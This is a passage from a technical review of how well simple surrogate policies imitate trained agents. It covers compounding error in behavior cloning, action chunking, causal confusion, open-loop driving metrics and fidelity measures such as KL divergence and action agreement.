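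- The learner returns a "simple" surrogate. Its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any random noise has the same distribution everywhere.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such tasks in which a learner can get the error on the agent's own states down to some small ε. But for every learner that returns simple surrogates, there is a task in the family where the surrogate's extra cost is at least on the order of

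$$\min\left(1.05^T \varepsilon,\ \text{a constant}\right)$$

For a 100-step task, 1.05^T is about 130, and for 200 steps it is about 17,000. The constant is smaller if the surrogate is allowed to have steeper slopes or sharper curves. The result holds however the learner uses the recordings, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data and rewards.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need different slopes. The state has two coordinates, x and y. In the recordings that start near the resting state, x is always 0, so they show only how the agent reacts to y. Its reaction cancels the effect of y on x. If a surrogate copies this reaction and has slope *a* in x, then for one choice of the constants x develops as follows:

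- In system A, x′ = (1.5 + a)x, which is stable if *a* is between −2.5 and −0.5.
- In system B, x′ = (−0.875 + a)x, which is stable if *a* is between −0.125 and 1.875.

No slope works for both systems, and nothing in the recordings distinguishes them. System A is stable without control only because x and y act on each other, and the agent's reaction to y removes part of that interaction. A surrogate that did nothing would be stable in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the agent.

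The initial deviation from x = 0 arises in runs that start farther away, as the other recordings do. In those recordings, the agent's first action is a complicated function of the state and brings x exactly to 0. The surrogate can only approximate this function, so it misses 0 by about ε, and the deviation grows from there.

If the system is unstable without control, the lower bound rises to order 2^T ε. This holds for every method that learns only from recordings, even if the surrogate has memory or jumps between actions. The number of state dimensions needed for the construction grows only logarithmically with T.

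These results apply only partly to surrogates of trained agents. Trees with constant leaves aren't smooth, so the 1.05^T result doesn't cover them, although the 2^T result does. More importantly, the theorem assumes the learner has no simulator and can't calculate the slope of the agent's network. Someone who has the network can calculate its slope in any state, and usually has a simulator too. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the system is stable with the *surrogate* in control, the surrogate does worse than the agent by at most a fixed multiple of its error on the agent's states. A learner who knew the system could consider only surrogates that keep it stable.

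### Which surrogates escape

Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the 1.05^T bound, using a simplified system x′ = ±ρx + u, where ρ > 1 and the sign is unknown. The action u = −ρx brings the state to 0 if the sign is plus, and u = ρx does so if it is minus. A smooth surrogate has a single slope near 0, so it fails for one of the signs. But a surrogate could alternate between the two actions, choose one at random, or switch abruptly depending on the size of x. A surrogate with memory could infer the sign from how the state responded to its last action.

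Ordinary behavior cloning with a smooth surrogate also avoids exponential error growth if the agent's recorded states are spread widely enough around its usual path and the agent stabilizes the system.

In experiments on the system from the proof, a network's error on held-out data fell during behavior cloning while its cost in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies tested, because this system damps deviations by itself. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary cloning, and improved further when they predicted and executed several actions at a time.

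### Action chunking

In action chunking, the surrogate observes the state, predicts the next ℓ actions, and carries them all out before observing the state again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this removes the exponential growth in error if the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough. The result also requires that the surrogate would stabilize some system, though not necessarily the real one. The error over a whole rollout is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the agent's states, and the constant doesn't depend on T.

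Chunking works here because a surrogate can't amplify a deviation while it isn't reacting. Suppose its reaction at the start of a chunk makes a deviation up to 10 times larger, and the system then reduces it by 20% per step. After 11 steps the deviation is smaller than before the chunk, since 10 × 0.8¹¹ is about 0.86. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the amplification.

On Tool Hang, a simulated robot task that requires precise insertion, Zhang and colleagues trained a surrogate to copy a deterministic network that could observe the full state. The surrogate succeeded much more often when it executed slightly longer chunks of actions, while training it to predict more actions had much less effect. On HalfCheetah, which is unstable without control, chunking severely hurt performance, as it would in the example x′ = 1.2x + u, where a deviation grows sixfold during a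 10-step chunk.

Robot arms often have a low-level controller that moves the hand to a requested position, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the system the surrogate controls stable. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether such stability is common in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added to one action a small error, about the size of a trained policy's typical error, and measured how quickly the run diverged from an undisturbed one.

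In most states, the deviation changed too little or too irregularly to classify, but in the rest it grew more often than it shrank. In one set of human demonstrations, the median growth rate ranged from 0.009 per step for moving a can to about 0.02 for Tool Hang, which makes a deviation roughly 1.2 to 1.6 times larger over the 24 steps measured. This growth is mild, and it may not continue at the same rate, since Goyal found that most of it comes early. But Tool Hang is also where Zhang and colleagues saw large gains from chunking, so damping by the system probably isn't the whole explanation. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage.

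Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, offer other explanations. On 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, a policy that chose a new action at every step based on an old observation did at least as well as chunking. One reason is that people react with a delay. Their actions were easiest to predict from what they had seen 10 steps earlier. That delay wouldn't apply to a surrogate of a network that reacts to the current state.

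Another of their explanations, which might apply here, is that a chunked policy resembles a group of models because it learns to predict the same action from several different earlier observations. When Lazzati and colleagues replaced the chunks with randomly chosen delays, the policy matched chunking in every setting they tried.

### Adding noise to the agent's rollouts

Different training data can fix a surrogate in an unstable system, where chunking can't. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the agent's actions as it plays, but record the action the agent chose before the noise was added. They mix these rollouts with noise-free ones.

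In the one-dimensional example, an agent at rest produces only the pair x = 0, u = 0, which is compatible with any slope. Once noise pushes the state to 0.1, the agent responds with −0.07, which shows that the slope is −0.7. With more dimensions, noise moves the state farthest in the directions where deviations grow most, so the data are most informative in the directions where the surrogate's accuracy matters most.

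Zhang and colleagues prove that, when a surrogate is fitted to a mix of ordinary and noisy rollouts, the ratio of its squared error over a rollout to its squared error on the mixed data grows at most linearly with T. The result assumes that the agent, system and surrogate are smooth. The system can be unstable without the agent, as long as the agent stabilizes it. The ordinary rollouts are necessary in general because noise shifts the agent's average path, so a surrogate fitted only to noisy rollouts may be inaccurate on the original path.

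On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger, although it collected all its data before training and so had none from the surrogate's own rollouts. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones led to very poor performance at a high noise level. Al-Tamari and Kadour's recordings also included noise, but each leaf of their tree still output a constant value.

### Rounding actions to a fixed set

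Rounding actions to a finite set of values, as many robot policies built like language models do, makes exact agreement possible again. The surrogate then predicts one of these values, but the rounding introduces an error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves that, for stochastic agents, an average rounding error of ε adds a loss at most on the order of T²ε. The proof assumes that the system is stable and that the surrogate's action probabilities change gradually with the state.

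For deterministic agents, the rounding method matters. Binning divides the range of actions into small intervals, so no action moves by more than a fixed amount. A learned quantizer is instead fitted to keep the *average* error small on recorded actions, and may move rare actions a long way. In an example constructed in the paper, the system is stable and the deterministic agent's actions vary gradually with the state. The learned quantizer's average error on the agent's states is on the order of ε, but the loss is proportional to T and does not shrink with ε. More data doesn't help, because the rounded actions lead to states that the agent rarely visits.

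A regression tree also allows only a finite set of actions and minimizes average error on recorded states. In that respect it is more like a learned quantizer than binning, though the paper doesn't analyze trees.

The paper's remedy is to learn a model of the system and let the surrogate act in simulation, starting from the real initial state. The real system then carries out the resulting list of actions. This reduces the rounding loss to the order of Tε, which is the best possible in general, but it depends on an accurate model and a stable system.

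### Why neighboring checkpoints behave differently

Small changes in a surrogate's weights can also have large effects on its rollouts. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, using Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot walks for up to 1,000 steps. To make imitation as easy as they could, they used a deterministic agent and system, gave the surrogate the same type of network as the agent, and trained it on 1,000 full-length rollouts.

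As training went on, the cloning loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the return swung wildly, even between checkpoints one update apart. Block and colleagues then took a checkpoint with a good return and moved its weights slightly in two directions. The loss changed almost linearly, while the return jumped up and down.

To find the cause, they tested 278 changes to the architecture, regularization and optimization. Larger networks, transformers and standard regularization didn't stop the swings, and neither did an unlimited supply of new rollouts. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced them, but made training slower or require more compute.

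Block and colleagues conclude that the swings come from the random choice of examples in each update. This noise moves the weights slightly and hardly affects the cloning loss, but the rollout amplifies it. They call the effect gradient variance amplification.

A small change in slope can determine whether deviations shrink or grow. If the system multiplies a deviation by 0.99 at each step under one checkpoint, the deviation has almost vanished after 1,000 steps. If the next checkpoint's slope differs by 0.02, the factor can become 1.01, and the deviation grows about 21,000-fold over the same number of steps. At a distance of 0.01 from the resting state, the two checkpoints' actions differ by only 0.0002. Block and colleagues prove a similar result for a constructed system, in which changing the slope by up to δ adds at most on the order of Tδ² to the cloning loss but can reduce the return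 by an amount that grows exponentially with Tδ.

The most effective remedy was to average the weights over the course of training. After each update, the average becomes

$$\text{new average} = (1-\gamma) \times \text{old average} + \gamma \times \text{current weights}$$

where γ is a small number. The averaged network is the one that acts. This greatly reduced the swings in every setup that Block and colleagues tried and never lowered performance, although in some tasks, such as Humanoid, the swings were milder to begin with. Without averaging, the return of a single checkpoint depends partly on luck, so one rollout score per surrogate is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

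## Why can a surrogate match most of the agent's actions and still behave differently?

Action agreement weights every state equally and measures only whether the two actions match. A surrogate can agree with the agent in almost every state but fail in the few that decide the outcome. It can also match the agent's actions by relying on a cue that correlates with them in the recordings but not once the surrogate is in control. If it predicts actions as numbers, it can output an average of the agent's actions that the agent never takes.

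### One wrong move that costs everything

A critical state is one in which a single wrong action costs much of the remaining reward. Bastani and colleagues use a toy problem to prove that, because of such states, action agreement can rank two surrogates in the wrong order. The game takes place on a row of squares whose length depends on T, the number of steps allowed. For T = 30 there are 19 squares, numbered −9 to 9, and the player starts at 0. The rules are:

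- The player can move left or right. From square −8, it can also move down to a prize worth 30 points.
- Square 9, at the right end, is worth 30 − α points, where α is between 0 and 1. The figures below use α = 0.5.
- Square −9, at the left end, is worth nothing.
- The game ends after the prize, after either end square, or after any move that isn't available.

The agent moves left eight times and then down, which earns 30 points. A surrogate that always moves left matches the agent's first eight moves, but it scores 0 because it doesn't turn down at square −8. Another surrogate always moves right, away from the prize, yet scores 29.5 at the other end.

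| Surrogate | Disagreement according to the proof | Disagreements per move made | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1/30 (3%) | 1 in 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 29/30 (97%) | 9 in 10 | 29.5 |

Bastani and colleagues state the disagreement rates as 1/T and 1 − 1/T. Each surrogate makes only 10 moves before the game ends, so the rates per move are 10% and 90%, but the ranking is the same.

We can use the performance difference lemma to attribute the lost points to individual moves. The second surrogate's first eight moves right from square 0 lose nothing, because the agent could still turn around and reach the prize in time. From square 8, the agent would need 17 moves, and 22 remain. The ninth move, onto square 9, loses half a point. The first surrogate's single disagreement with the agent, at square −8, loses all 30 points.

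Always moving right is a good way to earn points, but it doesn't reproduce the agent's behavior. The two paths share only the starting square. If someone removed the reward at the right end, the surrogate's return would fall to 0 and the agent's wouldn't change. "Always move right" predicts none of the agent's nine choices. "Always move left" describes the agent better because it predicts eight of them, but it misses the one move that earns the reward.

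As a remedy, Bastani and colleagues propose giving more weight to errors in critical states. Their training algorithm, VIPER, weights each state by V(s) − min Q(s, a), the loss from taking the worst possible action there. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, whereas DAgger, which counts all disagreements equally, needed 7,967.

This weighting doesn't help in the toy problem, however. Every square from −8 to 8 has some move that loses all 30 points, such as moving down where there is no way down. These squares therefore all get the same weight, and always moving left still has the smaller weighted error. Given only these two surrogates, VIPER would choose the one that scores 0. The theorem avoids this because it weights each wrong action by the reward that action loses, V(s) − Q(s, a), rather than by the loss from the worst action. With two actions, as in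 cart-pole, the two measures are the same. Both measure lost reward, so a surrogate that minimizes either one could still head for the wrong end of the row.

### Agreement and score in trained agents

Surrogates of real agents show a similar split. The 2025 study *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* fitted simple models to agents that play Atari games. It looked for states on the boundary between two of the agent's actions, recorded the agent's action in each, and fitted the surrogate to those actions. This gave very little training data, with one boundary state for each pair of actions. That is 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18.

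A logistic regression agreed with its agent on 82.9% of actions but played Ms. Pac-Man badly, while a decision tree with only 54.7% agreement outscored its agent at Road Runner. The two surrogates copied different agents in different games, so this contrast is weaker than it looks. With 18 actions to choose from, some disagreements may also be between actions that have nearly the same effect.

The ReShap results of November 2026 include a cleaner comparison, because Qian and colleagues fitted several surrogates to the same agent and the same recordings. For the LunarLander agent described above, the tree matched the agent's actions more often than the logistic regression did but earned less than a quarter as much. The surrogates did not rank in the same order for every agent. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of its agent's, and each agent is named after the algorithm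 that trained it.

| LunarLander agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |

Mistakes in critical states are a plausible reason for the DQN result, since a wrong engine burst matters more just above the ground than high in the air. But this is a guess, because an average over all states can't show which states the tree got wrong.

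ReShap also includes an A2C agent for Ms. Pac-Man that took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The tree fitted to it has a single leaf and matches it perfectly, but Qian and colleagues rightly treat this match as uninformative. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. If an agent takes one action 80% of the time, a surrogate that ignores the state and always takes that action will agree with the agent 80% of the time.

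### The brake light

A surrogate can also match the agent's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car has a dashboard light that turns on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, without detecting pedestrians. But when the network drives, the light turns on only after the network has braked, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. When the same network is trained with the dashboard covered, it learns to brake based on the road, and it drives well.

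De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, now better known as causal confusion. The light and the driver's action both depend on what happened a moment earlier. A driver who was braking for a pedestrian is probably still braking, so the light predicts the action well in any recording of the driver, including recordings held back for testing. It stops being a good predictor only when something other than the driver controls the brake.

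To test the effect, researchers gave some surrogates the agent's previous action as an extra input. In three Atari games, they printed it as a number in the corner of the screen. In Mountain Car and Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, they added it to the list of numbers that describe the state. Other surrogates with the same architecture learned from the same recordings without this input. All the surrogates reached almost zero error on held-out data.

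The surrogates with more information needed many more recordings to reach the same return as those with less, or never reached it. In Pong, the surrogate that could see the previous action had lower error on held-out recordings but lower reward in play.

Their paper also cites a result by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Networks given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than those without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But they drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

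De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs actually cause the agent's actions. They train a single network with a random selection of its inputs hidden each time, so that it can act on any subset of them. Then they search for the right subset in one of two ways:

- They let the network play with different subsets, record the returns, and fit a linear model that estimates how much each input helps.
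- They find states in which the subsets lead to different actions, and ask the agent what it would do there.

The first method worked in most of De Haan and colleagues' tests. In Mountain Car and Hopper, it identified the true causes after a few dozen games, and in Pong and one other Atari game, it removed the harm caused by the printed number. The second method helped in Mountain Car and Hopper, with far fewer queries than DAgger, but did not help in the Atari games. They tested both methods only on tasks to which they had added the misleading cue.

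The method also needs inputs that separate causes from other information. Mixing the Mountain Car inputs with a random rotation made the result worse. The first method has a further problem for someone who wants an explanation, because it chooses inputs by return. If the agent depends on a useless cue, a search for the highest return will tend to remove that cue from the surrogate.

### Copying the last action

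The misleading cue can also be the agent's previous action, even if nothing on the screen displays it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. Suppose the recording has 300 steps of braking followed by 300 steps of accelerating. A surrogate that always repeats the driver's previous action is right 599 times out of 600, an agreement of 99.8%. Its one error is at the only critical step, the switch from braking to accelerating, so if it controlled the car, it would brake forever.

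Wen and colleagues looked for this behavior in six simulated robot tasks. They hid all velocities, so a surrogate had to compare the two latest sets of joint positions to work out how the robot was moving. From the same comparison, it could roughly infer the agent's last action. To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The surrogate's actions were easier to predict than the agent's in all six tasks. In Hopper, the prediction error for the surrogate was about one eighth of that for the agent. Surrogates with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some surrogates controlling a running robot never started to move.

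The remedy trains two networks against each other. The first turns the observations into features from which the surrogate chooses its action. The second is trained to recover the *previous* action from these features, and the first is trained to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct current action, so training does not push the first to remove information that the two actions share. Without that extra input, the first network would have to discard much of what the surrogate needs.

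In Hopper, this made the surrogate fit the recorded actions far less closely but behave better. Its squared error on held-out data was more than ten times that of ordinary behavior cloning, but its return was higher, at 683 versus 293. A further limit on how much information the features can carry raised the return to 1,086, compared with the agent's 1,780.

In all six tasks, the full method did about as well as or better than every other method that learned only from recordings. But on a humanoid robot it earned only 671 points, compared with the agent's 4,963, and Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement yet with camera images as input. DAgger did better than the full method in most tasks after 1,000 queries to the agent. On the walker, DAgger reached 2,170 points, compared with 1,296 for the full method and 2,428 for the agent.

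### Driving without looking

Self-driving research provides an example of this problem, with human drivers as the agent. The nuScenes dataset contains about 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Researchers often use it for open-loop evaluation, in which they score a model's predictions on recorded data and never let it drive. The model predicts where the car will be over the next three seconds, and the score is the distance between the predicted positions and where the human driver went.

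*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network with no cameras or other sensors that look at the road. It received only the car's recent positions, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 meters for VAD, a leading system with cameras. Zhai and colleagues call their own model an "impractical toy" that could not drive in the real world.

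The result is possible because most of the recorded driving is uneventful. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) report that the car goes straight in 73.9% of the data. A rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed has an error of 0.83 meters, which is lower than that of two leading camera-based systems, VAD (1.25 meters) and UniAD (1.03 meters), when they have no access to the car's own motion.

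Li and colleagues then tested whether VAD relies more on camera images or on the car's speed when it has both. When they replaced all the images with blank ones, VAD could no longer detect any objects, but its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. When they kept the real images but gave VAD half the car's true speed, the error rose to 3.19 meters. So even a model that receives images of the road may make little use of them.

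Zhai and colleagues' network fails almost completely when it controls a simulated car. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports a success rate of 1%, and *ReAL-AD* (2025) reports 0% on another benchmark, Bench2Drive. The network's prediction errors in these two tests were also high, at 8.36 and 3.39 meters. Low error on recorded drives is generally a poor guide to how well a model drives, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) recounts, but recordings of harder situations can at least expose a model that only extrapolates.

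Better metrics have helped less. Li and colleagues proposed measuring how often a predicted path crosses the edge of the road. Their own version of the network without cameras did so in 2.93% of cases, compared with 1.59% for UniAD. This separates the two more clearly than average error does. But when they set VAD's speed input to zero, it predicted that the car would hardly move, and its score on the new metric improved. They acknowledge this as a limitation.

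There is no known general fix for misleading cues. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including robot policies that associate actions with particular camera angles and ignore their instructions. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another. DAgger is a general alternative, but it is resource-intensive. The paper also notes that some researchers attribute the failures to distribution shift rather than confusion about causes.

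### Why a wrong cue is also a wrong explanation

A surrogate that depends on the wrong cue is a false explanation of the agent even if nobody uses it to control anything. Suppose a researcher fits a small decision tree to a driving agent, and the tree's first split is on whether the brake light is on. The tree predicts almost all of the agent's recorded actions, so a reader would conclude that the agent brakes because of the light.

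But people also want to use an explanation to predict what the agent would do if something were different. If the bulb fails, the agent still brakes for the pedestrian, but the tree predicts that it will drive on. If the bulb is stuck on and the road is empty, the tree predicts that the agent will stop. An engineer who trusted the tree would check the dashboard wiring and miss any fault in how the agent detects pedestrians.

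Small surrogates may be especially prone to this. A decision tree with three splits can't represent everything that determines whether the agent brakes, but the agent's last action summarizes most of it in a single variable. If that variable is available, directly or through something like the brake light, splitting on it will often reduce the error most.

One can test whether the surrogate relies on the same cues as the agent by changing one input, leaving the others alone, and comparing their actions. This is how Li and colleagues discovered that VAD barely used its cameras. However, the agent's response may be arbitrary if the edited state is one it could never encounter. The agent may also use the suspicious cue itself, in which case a faithful surrogate should too.

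### Averages of different actions

Squared error creates a separate problem when the agent does different things in the same situation. Suppose that an agent drives toward a rock and steers sharply left (−1) half the time and sharply right (+1) the other half. If the surrogate's output is p, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2}(p+1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(p-1)^2 = p^2 + 1$$

The squared error is smallest at p = 0, which means driving straight into the rock, something the agent never does. A surrogate that always steers right takes one of the agent's own actions and avoids the rock, but its squared error is 2, twice the minimum.

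This can also happen when the agent favors one direction. If it steers right (+1) 70% of the time and left (−1) 30% of the time, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, a slight right turn that may still hit the rock.

The overall fit can look excellent. Suppose that only 1% of states involve a rock, and that in the other states steering has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the surrogate predicts it exactly. With p = 0 at the rocks, R² is 0.96, the highest possible for a surrogate that gives a single output in each state. A surrogate that always steers right at the rocks never crashes but has a lower R² of 0.92.

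Even if an agent always takes the same action in the same state, a simple surrogate can average conflicting actions by treating different states alike. Suppose the agent steers left around rocks that are slightly to the right, and right around rocks that are slightly to the left. Each state has one correct action, but a tree leaf that covers both positions will output a steering value close to 0.

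ReShap's linear regression is the closest thing to an experiment on this. LunarLander numbers its actions 0 (do nothing), 1 (fire the left engine), 2 (fire the main engine) and 3 (fire the right engine). Qian and colleagues fitted a single formula to these numbers and rounded the result. If an agent fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the formula gives their average, 2, and the surrogate fires the main engine.

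They also fitted logistic regressions to the same data, which score each action separately and pick the one with the highest score. For the PPO agent, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the agent's return, while linear regression's return was −258.1% of the agent's. In Road Runner, which has 18 actions, linear regression scored almost nothing, while logistic regression kept at least 90% of the return for both agents that used more than one action. Averaging is probably only part of the reason linear regression did worse. The order of the action numbers is also arbitrary, and logistic regression has more coefficients to fit.

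When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the usual remedy is to predict a probability for each one, and these results suggest that it works. For continuous actions, a surrogate can learn the whole distribution of the agent's actions and draw from it, as the diffusion policies described above do. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this to driving and reports a success rate of 55.0% on Bench2Drive, compared with 25.6% for the best of three systems that predict the controls directly. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding averages.

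Action agreement becomes misleading in another way when a surrogate chooses at random. If a surrogate has learned exactly the same probabilities as the agent that steers right 70% of the time, and both draw independently, they choose the same action with a probability of 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A surrogate that always steers right agrees with the agent 70% of the time, so it scores higher than the exact copy.

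A surrogate with the right action probabilities at every step may still not reproduce the agent's path. Suppose the agent has a memory, picks a side at random when it first sees the rock, and holds that direction for five steps. A surrogate without a memory gets almost the same position as input at each of these steps, so it may pick a side at random again every time. With even odds, it steers the same way all five times in only about 6% of attempts. In the rest, it switches sides at least once and may end up back in the middle of the road. Predicting several actions at once, as in action chunking, can avoid this because one random choice covers all five steps.

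## Which measurements predict whether a surrogate will behave like the agent?

The best predictors are measurements that compare whole rollouts or test the surrogate in states it reaches itself. Average error on recordings of the agent is the easiest to measure but usually the least predictive, although a different error formula or better-chosen recordings can improve it a lot. Much of the evidence comes from driving and robotics, where the agent is often a person rather than a neural network.

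### Eight measurements

In the table, a task has T steps and a return between 0 and R, and "loss" means J(agent) − J(surrogate). The guarantees for action agreement and for ρ assume both policies are deterministic.

| Measurement | Formula | States it uses | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value error | Average of (Q̂ − Q)², where Q̂ is the surrogate's prediction and Q is the agent's output | Recorded states | None from an average alone |
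| Action agreement on the agent's states | 1 − e, where e is the share of these states with different actions | The agent's rollouts | Loss ≤ RTe |
| Action agreement on the surrogate's states | 1 − e′, where e′ is the share of these states with different actions | The surrogate's rollouts | Loss ≤ uTe′, where u is the most that one wrong action can lose |
| Cost-weighted disagreement | Sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over a rollout, using the agent's true values | The surrogate's rollouts | Its average equals the loss |
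| Summed KL divergence | K, the sum over a rollout of the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities | The agent's rollouts | Loss ≤ R√(K/2) |
| Trajectory distance | ρ, the share of rollouts with at least one disagreement, or the squared Hellinger distance D² | Complete rollouts | Loss ≤ Rρ, and loss ≤ 4RD² for a deterministic agent |
| Difference in state visits | Half the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference in visit frequency | Rollouts of both | Loss ≤ T × the difference, if each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state |
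| Difference in return | J(agent) − J(surrogate) | Rollouts of both | This is the loss itself |

These guarantees hold in only one direction. A surrogate loses little reward if ρ is close to 0, but it may also lose little when ρ is close to 1, as can happen with a small cart-pole tree. So a measurement with a strong guarantee may still predict poorly for surrogates that are far from perfect, and only experiments can show which measurements rank those surrogates correctly.

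Researchers use "value error" for two different things. Liu and colleagues, in the 2018 comparison of regression trees, compared the surrogate's predicted Q-values with the network's outputs. Dahlin and colleagues instead compared the two policies' returns from the same m starting states:

$$\text{value error} = \frac{1}{\max_s |V_{\text{surrogate}}(s)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\left(V_{\text{agent}}(s) - V_{\text{surrogate}}(s)\right)^2}$$

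This second version measures what happens when the surrogate is in control, so it is closer to a difference in return than to regression fidelity.

Cost-weighted disagreement has the strongest guarantee, because it is the sum in the performance difference lemma. Its average equals the difference in return, which is much easier to measure directly, but calculating it also shows *where* the surrogate loses reward. To weight each disagreement, a researcher can let the agent continue once after its own action and once after the surrogate's, though this takes many repetitions if the environment is random. The agent's own Q-values take less computation, but they can never show that the surrogate's action is better than the agent's.

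The visit frequency d(s) is the share of time steps that a policy spends in state s. If the reward r(s) depends only on the state, the return over T steps is T times the sum of d(s) × r(s). Two policies with the same visit frequencies therefore earn the same return under every reward of this kind, not just the one the agent learned from. If states are continuous, the researcher has to group them into cells, and the result depends on the cell size. Visit frequencies also don't capture order, so a cart that spends 250 steps on the left and then 250 on the right has the same frequencies as one that does the reverse.

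Trajectory distance takes order into account, but ρ is useless if the agent acts at random, since even an exact copy will soon disagree with it. For such agents, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker bound based on D²:

$$J(\text{agent}) - J(\text{surrogate}) \le \sqrt{6\,\sigma^2 D^2} + \text{a term that shrinks faster}$$

Here σ² measures how much the agent's random choices affect its return, and it is at most the variance of that return. When D² = 0.01, a deterministic agent's surrogate can lose at most 4% of R, but for an agent whose return varies as much as possible, the first term alone allows a loss of 12% of R.

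### Small differences at each step add up

The KL divergence between two sets of action probabilities, p for the agent and q for the surrogate, is the sum of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions. To extend it to whole rollouts, write the probability of a trajectory as a product:

$$P(o) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent and the surrogate act in the same environment, so if we divide one trajectory probability by the other, the starting state and the transitions cancel. Only the action probabilities remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. Averaging over the agent's rollouts gives the chain rule:

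$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{agent}}\,\|\,P_{\text{surrogate}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{agent}}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

A divergence of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.01 over 10 steps and to 1 over 1,000 steps. If the total divergence is K, Pinsker's inequality implies that the agent's and the surrogate's probabilities of any event in a rollout, such as the pole falling before the end, differ by at most √(K/2).

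If a surrogate gives a deterministic agent's action a probability of 99.9% in every state, its divergence per step is log(1/0.999), or about 0.001. For this surrogate, the largest possible difference is exactly the chance that it makes at least one mistake.

| Steps | Summed KL | Pinsker's limit | Exact difference for the 99.9% surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 22% | 10% |
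| 1,000 | 1 | 71% | 63% |

If each step can earn 1 point, the limits allow a loss of up to 0.7 points out of 10 in the short task and 707 out of 1,000 in the long one. The same per-step score is therefore good evidence that the surrogate will behave like the agent for 10 steps, but almost no evidence that it will for 1,000. Once K reaches 2, Pinsker's limit is 100%, so it no longer restricts the possible loss.

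Like the chance of a first disagreement, summed KL can be computed from the agent's states alone, but it still limits what the surrogate does when it is in control. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats KL divergence and squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions as natural measures of imitation. But for small deterministic trees, summed KL is usually infinite, like the χ² divergence described earlier.

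### Evidence from simple control tasks

Dahlin and colleagues compared action agreement with their version of value error in Mountain Car. They used 167,085 recorded states to fit 16 trees, with depths from 2 to 9, to a deep Q-network with 1,419 parameters. Eight were ordinary decision trees, and eight were soft trees, which give each branch a probability instead of always taking one. They measured action agreement on a grid of 10,000 states and value error from 400 starting states, then compared both with the average return over 100 ordinary games.

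Agreement rose with depth for the ordinary trees, and trees of depth 7 or more matched or slightly exceeded the network's return. Among the soft trees, the depth-5 tree had the highest agreement and came closest to the network's return. Value error hardly changed with depth, though it rose slightly for the ordinary trees. Dahlin and colleagues conclude that agreement was the better predictor, but they base this on plots and do not report a correlation.

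Value error compares actual returns, yet it predicted return poorly here. One likely reason is that the 400 starting states covered the whole range of positions and speeds, while ordinary games start near the bottom of the valley with the car at rest. Another is that value error counts any difference from the agent, so a tree scores worse for reaching the top faster than the network. Value error may still be a reasonable measure of fidelity.

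The pattern was less clear in cart-pole. Ordinary trees had nearly the same agreement and return at every depth, so there was little variation in return to predict. All but one of the soft trees with higher agreement than the ordinary trees matched the network's return.

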